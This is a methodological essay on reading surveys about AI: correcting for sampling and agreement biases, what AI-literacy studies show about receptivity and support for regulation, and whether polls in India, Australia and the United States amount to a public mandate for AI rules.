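Changes over time within one country usually need the smallest discount, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. Suppose a survey's figure for a country is always 30 points above the true share. If the figure rises from 67% to 72%, the true share has risen from 37% to 42%, so the five-point rise is correct even though both figures are too high.

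The cancelling is only approximate. If 20% of a sample agree with everything, a real rise of ten points among the others appears as a rise of only eight points across the whole sample.

The Ipsos figures show how often the conditions for a clean trend fail.

| Claim a good understanding of AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 84% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| South Africa | 78% | 76% | 77% | 83% |
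| India | 64% | 64% | 67% | 82% |
| Australia | 59% | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Japan | 43% | 44% | 41% | 48% |

India's figure barely moved for three rounds, then rose by 15 points when Ipsos switched to the more affluent sample. Excitement about AI products also jumped in India that year, while it rose by one point in Japan and fell by two in Thailand. India's rise in understanding was ten points larger than the international average's, but that gap only roughly indicates the effect of the new sample, since understanding in India could have changed faster or more slowly than elsewhere. It is better to start a new trend line for India in 2026.

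South Africa's six-point rise is within the margin of error for a change between two samples of 500, which is about seven points. Japan's seven-point rise is harder to attribute to chance because about 2,000 people there answered in 2025. However, 2025 was Japan's lowest year, and the rise since 2024 is only four points.

Between 2024 and 2025, the average change across the 30 countries was about half a point, and the standard deviation of the changes was about four points. Random samples of the sizes Ipsos reported for 2025 would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.6 points, so something besides sampling error also moved the figures, whether real change or small differences in how Ipsos collected the answers. As a rough guide, a change of less than about eight points in one country is fairly ordinary for this survey. Among the countries in the table, only India's jump in 2026 is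 well outside that range.

Stanford HAI's chapter on public opinion highlights one of these changes, a 14-point rise in nervousness about AI in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest in any country. The Ipsos figures for India were 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, so half of the rise only reversed the previous year's fall. The largest change among 30 countries is also likely to reflect chance or a change in the fieldwork on top of any real movement.

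The bias of an online survey can also change over time even if its method stays the same. An earlier Pew Research Center survey found that 56% of Indian adults were online, which left 44% offline, compared with about a third in 2025. (The earlier survey also counted people who only had access through a smartphone, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable.) If 80% of Indians online and 15% of those offline would claim to understand AI, an online survey would have overstated the true share by about 29 points at the earlier date and about 22 in 2025. It would have shown 80% both times, even though the true share had risen by seven points.

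What people mean by "AI" can also change, even if the question's wording stays the same. Some of the rise in the Ipsos average, from 67% in 2025 to 72% in 2026, could come from this, and some from the change in the list of countries.

Different surveys can also disagree about a trend in the same country. According to *From adoption to autonomy* (2026), a report by the consulting firm EY, the share of Australians who report a good understanding of AI roughly doubled in a year. Ipsos found a rise from 67% to 69%. EY's share must have started at 50% or less to double, so its question or sample must differ a great deal from Ipsos's. Neither survey has to be wrong, but a journalist could use EY's to write that Australians are rapidly learning about AI and Ipsos's to write that little has changed.

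Before quoting a trend, it helps to look at figures from more than two years and check that the pollster used the same method throughout.

### Correcting for the same thing twice

The four terms overlap, so adding up all the corrections can remove more error than there was. People who agree with everything will also claim to know made-up terms if the survey presents those terms as statements to agree with. Subtracting one allowance for agreeing and another for overclaiming would then count those people twice. The two allowances together gave a range of 0 to 22 points for India, so the upper end of that range is probably too high.

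Using the excited and nervous answers to correct for a habit of agreeing can lead to a similar mistake. Both answers were 32 points more common in India than in Japan in 2026. If the habit caused the whole difference, and added as much to the statement about understanding, it would explain nearly all of India's lead on that statement. But people in an affluent, online sample may also be both more excited and more nervous about AI, so part of the 32 points may come from coverage. Someone who subtracted 32 points for agreeing and then scaled the remaining 50% down by awareness would get 23% for India, partly by correcting for the same sample twice.

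Analysts should not apply shrinkage after a full correction either, unless they work out a new *w* and a new average for the corrected figures. Moving India's corrected 38% halfway to the uncorrected average of 72% would give 55%, which undoes more than a third of the correction for no reason. In general, correcting the terms one by one is better where there is evidence for them, and shrinkage is better kept for comparisons where there is none.

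Readers can also be tempted to discount only the results they dislike. A campaigner who dismisses India's 79% figure for excitement because the sample was affluent should be equally sceptical of its 63% figure for nervousness. An industry group that blames a question's wording for pessimistic American answers should check whether the same wording produced the optimistic Chinese ones. A simple safeguard is to write down the ranges for all the countries before looking at their results, and to publish the original figures next to the corrected ones.

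Corrections can also raise a figure. If Japanese respondents avoid agreeing, or set a high bar for a "good" understanding, Japan's 48% is too low, and a procedure that only subtracts points would make the error larger. Pew's awareness figures are self-reported, like the Ipsos ones, so they need the same scrutiny. Some Indians may have told interviewers they had heard a little about AI to avoid seeming ignorant, and in that case even the 46% behind India's corrected figure is too high.

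## Finding out whether knowledge changes opinions about AI

Adjusting self-reported understanding downward shows how many people know about AI, but most readers of a survey care more about what the public wants. Errors in self-ratings matter to them only if informed and uninformed people want different things. Suppose 40% of a country's adults know a good deal about AI and 60% do not. If 70% of both groups want the government to test new AI systems, support is 70% even if the survey misjudges who is informed. But if 50% of the informed and 80% of the uninformed want the tests, the survey will show 68% support, which could fall towards 50% as people learn more.

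### People who know less and want AI more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) is the best-known evidence that knowledge matters. It found that people who know less about AI are generally more willing to use it. In four small polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, that people who know more would want to use AI more. The team also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company, and all of them said they would aim AI products at customers who know more.

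The team measured knowledge with two multiple-choice tests. The first has 25 questions, such as where data "in the cloud" is stored and what training data is for. The second has 17 questions, which two chatbots wrote from a published list of AI skills. In one question, respondents pick which of four things does not use AI (a basic calculator). Both tests have flaws. The first includes a question about American health privacy law, which has little to do with AI. In the second, respondents choose the term for AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. "General AI" is scored as correct and "Strong AI" as wrong, although many writers use the two terms for the same thing.

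Six of the seven studies measured one overall relationship between knowledge and willingness to use AI. The correlations in the table are derived from the team's published test statistics.

| Study | Who took part | Measure of willingness | Correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four statements about AI | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | How far they would let a chatbot write four assignments | −0.23 |
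| 3 | 401 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 people on Prolific | The four statements from Study 1 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 people on Mechanical Turk | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

If you picked two people at random from Study 4, the one with the higher test score would be more willing to use AI about 40 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. In Study 5 the figure would be 48. The journal's publisher, the American Marketing Association, summarised the research under a stronger headline, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025). Only Study 3 asked people what they had used, and the others asked about attitudes or imagined choices.

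Tully and colleagues think AI seems magical to people who know little about it. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot writes a love poem may suppose it has feelings and be awed. Someone who knows it works by finding patterns in text will be less impressed. In Study 4, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this accounted statistically for part of the link between low knowledge and willingness.

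Study 5 ruled out two simpler explanations, that people who scored lower thought AI was more capable or that they feared it less. They rated it slightly less capable and feared its effect on humanity slightly more. So a person can be keen to use AI and also worried about it, and enthusiasm for AI products in a survey is not evidence of opposition to regulating them.

In Study 7, the relationship reversed for some tasks. The team gave 1,006 members of a consumer panel ten tasks. A random half got tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and the other half got tasks from the same fields that need qualities people and machines share, such as checking facts for a news outlet. Each extra correct answer on the 17-question test lowered people's preference for AI by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale for the first kind of task and raised it by 0.08 points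 for the second. If this is right, people who know more about AI are more selective about where they want it used, and whether informed people look keen or reluctant in a poll depends on which uses the pollster asks about.

None of the studies taught people about AI and measured the result. Low scorers could differ from high scorers in many other ways, and the team leaves it to future research to test whether teaching changes attitudes.

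### The comparison of 27 countries

The country study found the strongest correlation but has the weakest design. Tully and colleagues measured attitudes with an Ipsos survey of 19,504 online adults from late 2021. For each country, they averaged the shares of respondents who agreed with four statements: AI products will profoundly change my daily life, they will make my life easier, they have more benefits than drawbacks, and I trust companies that use AI as much as other companies. They measured knowledge with the "talent" score in an index by the news company Tortoise Media, which draws on data such as AI job titles, activity on programming sites and coursework. Where the talent score was ten times higher, average agreement was about 20 points lower, or about 12 points lower after adjusting for income, schooling and life expectancy.

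All four items count agreement as willingness, so no reversed statement offsets a habit of agreeing. Across countries, answers to the four items also rose and fell together almost perfectly (a reliability of 0.98), even though one item is about how much AI will change people's lives, not whether the change is welcome. Either a national habit of agreeing or a real difference in enthusiasm would produce that pattern.

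The comparison of India and Japan allowed for a difference of up to ten points in readiness to agree. If people in countries with few AI specialists were also the readiest to agree, a difference of that size could produce most of the remaining 12 points. But readiness to agree is unlikely to follow the talent scores that closely, and the adjustment for development has probably removed some of its effect already. A fair guess is that it explains part of the result and that the true link across countries is weaker than the published one.

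The talent score also measures specialists, while the attitudes come from the public. A country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI. In poorer countries, Ipsos's samples are also better connected than the general population.

Study 5 is a useful check because it tested individuals' knowledge directly and asked them about the same four statements. They rated their agreement from "not at all" to "very much" instead of answering yes or no, and the correlation between knowledge and agreement was only −0.07. National averages usually correlate more strongly than individual answers, but the gap here is large enough that other differences between countries probably explain much of the country pattern.

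### Little-used tools and careless answers

In Study 3, people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months: writing assistants such as ChatGPT, image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. The team averaged the answers. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the public data and separated writing assistants from the other four.

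For those four, the link was strong. Each standard deviation of extra knowledge cut the odds of having used such a tool by about a third. The model predicts that 50% of people with very low scores had never used a given tool, compared with 82% of people with very high scores. For writing assistants, the figures were 27% and 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, the result for writing assistants depends on which other traits the analysis adjusts for. Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for age, income, general knowledge, desire for autonomy and sex. When the analysis instead adjusted for the traits Tully and colleagues used, which include readiness to adopt technology, people who knew less did use writing assistants significantly more often. Inouzhe Valdes therefore does not conclude that the true link between knowledge and use is zero. The more reliable finding is that the link is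 weaker for writing assistants than for the other tools.

Writing assistants are now the most familiar kind of AI. If low knowledge is linked mainly to trying unfamiliar products, that link could fade over time as the products become ordinary.

A small number of people who clicked through the survey without reading it could also have created the strong link between low scores and wide use. Such people will both claim to use obscure tools and fail the knowledge test. Bogus answers distort the results most when the real answer is rare, and for each of the four less familiar kinds of tool, 65% to 78% of participants had never used it. Bogus respondents would have much less effect on the figures for writing assistants, which about two thirds of participants had used.

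The same problem could affect the other studies. Someone who clicks at random on a seven-point scale averages four, the middle. If attentive people mostly prefer a human for a task, random clickers will look keener on AI than attentive people do.

The figures from Study 7 fit this explanation well. A person guessing on its 17-question test would get about four right, because each question has four options. Participants with the average score of ten rated AI 1.17 steps higher for the shared tasks than for the human ones. This gap was 0.19 steps smaller for each point lower they scored, so it almost disappears at a score of four. People who clicked without reading would show no gap, because they would not notice which tasks they had. But the theory also predicts a smaller gap among people who know less, so the pattern does not show which explanation is right.

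The attention checks suggest that carelessness is not the whole explanation. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed one, and excluding them did not change the finding. Studies 3 to 7 excluded people who failed such checks, though the simple sums used in Studies 4 and 5 will not have caught every careless respondent. The data are public, so researchers could test the explanation further by checking whether the links hold among people who scored well above chance.

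### What better-informed people want from regulation

Being willing to use AI is different from wanting it regulated. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about regulation. Dynata drew the respondents from its online panels.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal had three features: whether it aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Every respondent compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Because the features are combined at random, the effect of each one can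 be measured by how often people choose the proposals that have it. Respondents are also not asked to agree with a statement, so a habit of agreeing cannot inflate the result.

People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weakest in China, where it could have been due to chance. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

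After making their choices, respondents answered three factual questions about AI. To count as highly knowledgeable, a person had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as something people fear from AI. About 3,270 people, or 23%, got all three right. Their preference for safety over innovation was similar to everyone else's, but they preferred governments to firms more strongly.

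They were also more supportive of regulation in general. On a seven-step question about whether AI requires regulation, they scored a modest 0.26 of a step higher than the others, after adjusting for country, age, education, income and several attitudes. By comparison, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 of a step higher than those who saw it as an opportunity.

Average support for regulation was 5.28. If the other 77% came to think like the best informed, it would rise by about 0.2, to 5.48. This rough estimate assumes that knowledge causes the difference, which the survey cannot show. But it suggests that in these countries, better knowledge would slightly strengthen support for regulation rather than reverse it.

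The knowledge test was crude. Someone who understood how AI works but had never heard of Anthropic would count as less informed, just like someone who got everything wrong. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the comparison in advance, and they call it exploratory.

Carelessness could explain this result too, since 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check. People who skim the questions get facts wrong and choose proposals more or less at random, which would make the less informed appear to have weaker preferences. But carelessness should also have weakened their preference for safety, which was about as strong as that of better-informed respondents.

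Social position affected the choice between safety and innovation more than knowledge did. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job favoured safety by about eight points less than people with none of the three. Well-informed people are often well educated too, so if a survey does not separate the two, an effect of class or occupation may look like an effect of knowledge.

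Other studies disagree about what else shapes these views. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 German survey and found that people who look for information are more aware of the European Union's plans for AI rules, but that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and how adequate they thought policy was. Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of left-right ideology on support for regulation, though they asked a different question in seven countries. If the German result holds more widely, a public information campaign could make more people aware of a law without increasing support for it.

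Differences between experts and the public may not show how knowledge changes opinions about AI. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate possible effects of AI. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. However, people who think AI is promising are more likely to make a career of it, so the experts' optimism may have come before their knowledge. Brauner and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier.

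### Informing people and asking again

The studies so far compare people who may differ in more than knowledge. A better method is to inform a random half of a sample and compare its answers with the other half's. Education, income and personality would then be the same in both halves on average, so a difference in opinion would come from the information or from chance.

Some surveys inform all respondents before asking for their views. In its 2025 questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland told Americans about problems with AI programs already in use, such as flawed decisions and unintended bias, and showed them arguments for and against regulation. The university reports that 79% then favoured requiring AI programs to pass a government test before use, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. The overall figure was 81% the year before.

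Answers from people who have been briefed on AI are better evidence of considered opinion than answers from people who have never thought about it. But if everyone in the sample gets the briefing, the survey cannot show whether it changed anyone's mind. The choice of facts also matters, since a briefing that opened with medical discoveries might produce different answers from one that opened with biased decisions. Withholding the briefing from a random half of the sample would show how much it changed opinions.

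In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without attending the event. If support for a rule rises from 60% to 70% among participants but also from 60% to 66% in the control group, perhaps because of something in the news, the event added only four points.

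In one such poll, on AI in the public sector, people who learned more became more supportive of using AI, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from Stanford's centre for research on democracy (CDDRL). This seems to contradict Tully and colleagues, who warn that explaining AI may make it less appealing. Both findings may be right, since public services often use AI for routine tasks, and in Study 7 well-informed people were keener on AI for tasks of that kind. But the poll did not randomly assign how much people learned, and participants who already liked the idea of AI may have read the briefing more carefully.

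Companies have also used this method. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's first forum on AI chatbots, which had 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108 across four countries. In November 2025, six companies including Meta and Microsoft worked with Stanford on a forum about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that the 503 participants in the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During discussion, they became open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as the agent asking for approval before completing an action.

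The informed people's acceptance depended on protections that someone would have to enforce, so it isn't evidence that they want less regulation. The organisers' questions also shape what people discuss. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions, about how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them, and neither prompts people to say that companies should hold agents back.

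The study that comes closest to what a policymaker needs is a deliberative poll on an actual law. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes discussions held in October 2025 about the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which covers algorithms that make decisions in areas such as housing and healthcare. The participants were 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and the control groups had 273 and 67 people.

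Groups this small can reveal only large changes. The margin of error is about nine points when comparing 202 participants with 273 controls, and about 18 points in the Colorado comparison. Surveying the same people before and after improves the precision, but a shift of three or four points in support for a rule could still easily go unnoticed. People who agree to spend hours discussing AI policy may also differ from those who decline, so even a large shift among participants only suggests what the whole public would conclude.

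### Knowledge and confidence can pull in opposite directions

Self-ratings correlate only weakly with test scores, so a pollster who groups people by how well they say they understand AI is mostly grouping them by confidence. Confidence can be associated with different attitudes toward AI than knowledge is.

Study 3 by Tully and colleagues comes closest to showing, in the same people, that knowledge and confidence relate differently to AI use. It included a questionnaire on readiness to adopt new technology, a self-description that resembles confidence. People who scored higher on the AI test also described themselves as readier (a correlation of 0.27). But readier people used AI tools more (0.17), while people with higher test scores used them less (−0.28). When the researchers put both measures into one model, both links kept their direction, and the link with test scores became slightly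 stronger.

The contrast is larger when self-ratings are about AI itself. In the British sample that filled in the MAILS questionnaire, self-rated AI literacy correlated at 0.55 with a positive attitude to AI. In Study 5, test scores correlated at −0.07 with a favourable view. So if you picked two people at random, the one with the higher self-rating would be more positive about AI roughly 69 times in 100, but the one with the higher test score only 48 times. The samples and attitude questions differed, and a habit of giving high ratings probably inflates the first correlation, but the gap is too wide to come from that alone.

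The claim that "people who understand AI are more positive about it" therefore depends on how the pollster decided who understands AI. If the pollster used a statement like the one from Ipsos, the result may only show that confident people like AI. Concluding that teaching people about AI will make them welcome it would confuse confidence with understanding, and the test-based studies give little reason to expect that result.

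A survey could separate knowledge from confidence by asking the same people to respond to the Ipsos statement about understanding AI, a few factual questions and a question about regulation. If people who do well on the factual questions want different rules from people who do badly, even when they rate their own understanding the same, overall support for regulation is likely to change as the public learns more. If answers about regulation differ only with self-ratings, the divide is between confident and unsure people, and a public information campaign might not change it.

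## Judging a public mandate and forecasting law from it

Surveys about AI matter most to governments when someone presents the results as an instruction from the public. In the Melbourne and KPMG report, Gillespie and colleagues write that "there is a strong public mandate for AI regulation" because 70% of people believe regulation is necessary. A public mandate here means public support that is broad, stable and definite enough to justify a policy. Support of 70% is broad, but whether it is stable and definite depends on what people were agreeing to.

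### What the 70% agreed to

The statement was "Regulation of AI is needed", usually with a particular use of AI named. The survey randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. About 250 people in each country answered about each subject, and the 70% is the average across all four. Someone who wants rules for software that helps diagnose cancer, but not for chatbots, would count as a supporter or an opponent depending on which subject they were assigned.

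The support figure includes everyone who chose "somewhat agree" or higher. Another 17% thought regulation was not needed, and 13% were unsure. Support was lowest in India (48%) and the United Arab Emirates (57%) and highest in Finland (86%), and it fell between 60% and 80% in 41 of the 47 countries. The interviews took place between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, so the figures are almost two years old.

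A habit of agreeing with survey statements probably raised the 70%, because the statement favours regulation and respondents did not see its opposite. Evidence from American panels suggests the habit might add between two and seven points, which would leave a clear majority. But it cannot explain the order of the countries, because then the countries where people agree most readily would come first. India came last, although 73% of Indian respondents agreed that existing AI safeguards are adequate, and Finland came first, although northern Europeans tend to agree less than others do.

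The coverage problem is worse in the poorer countries. University graduates made up 87% of the Indian sample and 82% of the Egyptian one, so the 48% for India mostly describes graduates who answer online surveys. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, support for regulation rose with education. The Indians the Melbourne survey missed may therefore support regulation less than those it reached, or have no view on it.

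The word "needed" is also vague. A person can agree because they want new laws or because they value the laws they already have. Most people in the survey could not have been thinking of a particular law, since 83% knew of no law, regulation or policy that applied to AI in their country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of one, although the country belongs to the European Union, which has adopted a comprehensive AI Act.

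Even so, 43% of all respondents said that current rules and safeguards were adequate. Only 17% knew of any rules, so at least 26% called them adequate without knowing of any. Some of these answers may be reasonable, because one of the four statements behind the 43% asks whether safeguards make people feel comfortable, and a person can answer that without knowing any law. But it is unclear how many of the other answers reflect opinions people held before the survey.

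### Whether people have opinions to report

Political scientists have argued for more than sixty years about whether survey answers reflect real opinions. Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same political questions several times between 1956 and 1960. Many changed sides from one interview to the next, seemingly at random, and Converse concluded that they had no real opinion on those questions. John Zaller later gave a milder account, in which people hold a jumble of thoughts about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind, so that the morning's news or the previous question can change their answer.

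In the 17 countries covered by both Melbourne surveys, 71% of people said regulation was needed in both 2022 and 2024, even though the share of employees reporting that their organisation used AI had doubled. The total can stay the same while many individuals change their answers. Suppose 40% of a country firmly want regulation and the other 60% answer by tossing a coin. Every survey would show about 70% support, but about 30% of the public would change their answer from one survey to the next. Each Melbourne survey used new respondents, so the data cannot distinguish this case from one in which nobody changed their mind.

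The opposing argument is that people can know what they want protection from without knowing how the technology works. Few passengers could explain how an autopilot works, but almost all want someone to have tested it. A view about AI regulation may likewise rest on judgements that don't require technical knowledge, such as how much risk is acceptable and whether to trust companies to check their own products.

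Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment supports this argument. People preferred proposals that put safety ahead of innovation whether the subject was the workplace, policing or warfare, and the preference was strongest among those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. Random answers would not produce that pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found a similar pattern when it asked Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among people who expected AI's impact to be very negative, 83% said too little, compared with 57% of those who expected good and bad in equal measure and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

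The preferences are not overwhelming, however. In the experiment, a proposal that put safety first won about 56% of its comparisons, and one that put innovation first won about 44%. These figures understate the preference, because in some comparisons both proposals had the same aim. If the researchers drew each proposal's aim independently, the aims differed in about half the comparisons, and safety won about 62% of those. By the same calculation, rules written by governments won only about 53% of comparisons against rules written by technology firms.

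The Melbourne survey also found little difference between support for government and industry regulation, though both look popular in its figures. It asked separately about five possible regulators, and majorities endorsed each of them: international law (76%), joint regulation by government and industry (71%), the national government (69%), the industry itself (65%) and a new independent regulator (64%). At least 34% of people must have agreed both that the government should regulate AI and that the industry should, and they may well want both. But legislators can learn almost nothing from these answers about which regulator to choose, and those who have already chosen can cite majority support for any of the five.

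Each side is right about some questions. Many people have a real but moderate preference for caution over speed, and much weaker views about who should enforce it.

### Trusting a government to regulate something unfamiliar

Support for a goal is therefore different from support for a specific rule or a particular regulator, and a survey that measures one is poor evidence of the others. Trust in a regulator can also be high where many people have heard nothing about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indian adults trust their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share of the 25 countries, and 71% have "a lot" of trust, but only 46% had heard or read anything about AI.

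Pew appears to have asked everyone the trust question, since the published questionnaire shows no filter limiting it to people who had heard of AI. If so, at least 43% of Indian adults trust the government to regulate AI without having said that they had heard of it (89 + 54 − 100, where 54 is the share who had heard nothing or gave no answer). At least 24% trust it despite having told the interviewer, a few questions earlier, that they had heard nothing at all. If Pew had asked only people who had heard of AI, the 89% would describe about 41% of Indian adults.

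Respondents knew something about AI, because Pew's interviewers had read them a one-sentence definition. Still, the missing answers suggest that people were mostly thinking about the government. About 26% of Indians gave no answer when Pew asked whether AI made them excited or concerned, and 31% gave no view on whether the European Union could regulate it, but only 6% had no view on whether India could.

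In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were also more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican did, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. A change of government could reverse this gap even if people's knowledge of AI stayed the same.

An Indian minister could honestly say that the public trusts the government with AI, but not that it wants an AI law, let alone a particular one. The same 89% could be used to justify strict rules, light rules or none. In the Melbourne survey, well-educated Indians were the least likely of all to say that regulation is needed.

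### Testing the American mandate

The United States has enough polls to test properly whether a policy has a public mandate. Support should hold up when pollsters reword the question or mention the policy's downsides. It should also last over time and hold among people who know something about the subject, and people should still consider the issue important when they rank it against others.

The best recent poll comes from the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, and uses a randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults interviewed in late September 2026 said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% chose "about right". About eight in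 ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The table lists other pollsters' results on rules and regulators, from the most general aims to the most specific choices. The Future of Life Institute (2025) campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so the wording of its question deserves more attention than the percentage.

| What people were asked to support | Result | Poll |
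|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control (goal) | About 80% call it extremely or very important | Labow |
| A careful approach to developing AI, rather than rapid advancement (goal) | 80% | Fox News |
| Independent safety standards for AI companies (rule) | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven (rule) | Just under two thirds | Future of Life Institute |
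| Federal government in the lead, rather than the states (regulator) | 52% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Who should oversee AI (regulator) | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% | Fox News |

The view that AI is moving too fast holds up well across question wordings. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) describes a February survey that also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. In that survey, 63% said "too quickly", almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. The extra option seems to have drawn people away from the other two answers, since 19% chose "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said AI was moving too fast. No more than 8% said it was moving too slowly in any of the three polls.

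Views on what to do about AI depend more on the question. The Future of Life Institute found a majority in favor of a pause, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A pause "until safety is proven" is attractive partly because few people would argue for releasing something unproven. A forecaster should not treat either poll as a measure of support for an actual moratorium, with a date and a list of companies that must comply.

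Poll results on extinction also vary, though less widely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk. People can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, points out that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

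There is little evidence on whether people would still favour caution about AI if it cost them money. The Fox News question asked voters to choose between caution and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose caution, but it didn't mention any cost to them personally. Opinion on data centres, the buildings that house AI computing equipment, shows how much a personal cost can matter. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

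More than a third of the supporters withdrew their support at the first $5. This doesn't directly show how support for regulation would change, and the same question might have raised it. But a pollster could test regulation similarly by asking whether people would still want safety tests if the tests delayed new medical tools by a year or raised the price of a chatbot subscription. Until someone does, the 86% for independent standards measures support only when no such drawback is mentioned.

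Most Americans have wanted more regulation of AI for at least two years. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI and 21% said it had gone too far. In the 2026 Annenberg survey, 53% of Republicans, the party more relaxed about AI, still said the government had done too little. General attitudes to AI have become more negative. The March Quinnipiac University Poll found that views of AI had worsened as more people used it, and Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views had become less favourable after improving for two years.

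Total concern about AI can grow, however, while the agreement between parties that helps a law to pass weakens. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

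For now, the parties agree on the main aims. The AP-NORC poll found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control and to protecting workers, though they differed over the environment and competition with other countries. Majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said the pace of AI was too fast.

**Knowledge.** In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, including the United States, better-informed people were slightly more supportive of regulation, so the public mandate for regulation probably does not depend on ignorance. American pollsters more often compare users of AI with non-users than informed people with uninformed ones. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a survey of 5,154 adults in which using AI seemed to raise people's confidence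 considerably faster than their knowledge. A poll that treats heavy users as the informed public would therefore mostly measure the opinions of confident people.

In the AP-NORC poll, about half of adults called promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. Many more said it of human control and jobs. But respondents could call every aim important, and all the aims concerned AI. None of these polls asked people to choose between AI regulation and, for example, lower food prices or cheaper healthcare, which is the choice members of Congress face when they decide how to spend their time.

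The polls show that neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI and 21% trust the Republicans more, a gap well within the margin of error. The largest group, 39%, trust neither. Voters who want AI regulated but trust neither party to do it have no obvious way to vote for regulation.

The American public has therefore given something like a mandate for more caution and more government involvement than there is now, but not for a particular law. Surveys have hardly tested that support against cost or competing priorities, two of the tests that would matter most to a legislator.

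### When a country has only one survey

Most countries have a much narrower range of polls, often only a single online survey. That survey can still provide part of the test if it covers the subject from more than one side.

In the Melbourne survey, fewer than half of respondents in India agreed that regulation is needed, 73% agreed that current safeguards are adequate, and a majority said there is already too much AI regulation. These answers are consistent with each other. A habit of agreeing would make people seem to want less regulation on the last two questions but more on the first. It is reasonable to conclude that educated, online Indians showed no majority demand for new AI rules in the winter of 2024–25. The answers from the United Arab Emirates are less consistent. There, 57% said regulation was needed and a majority said there was too much of it, so some people must have agreed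 with both.

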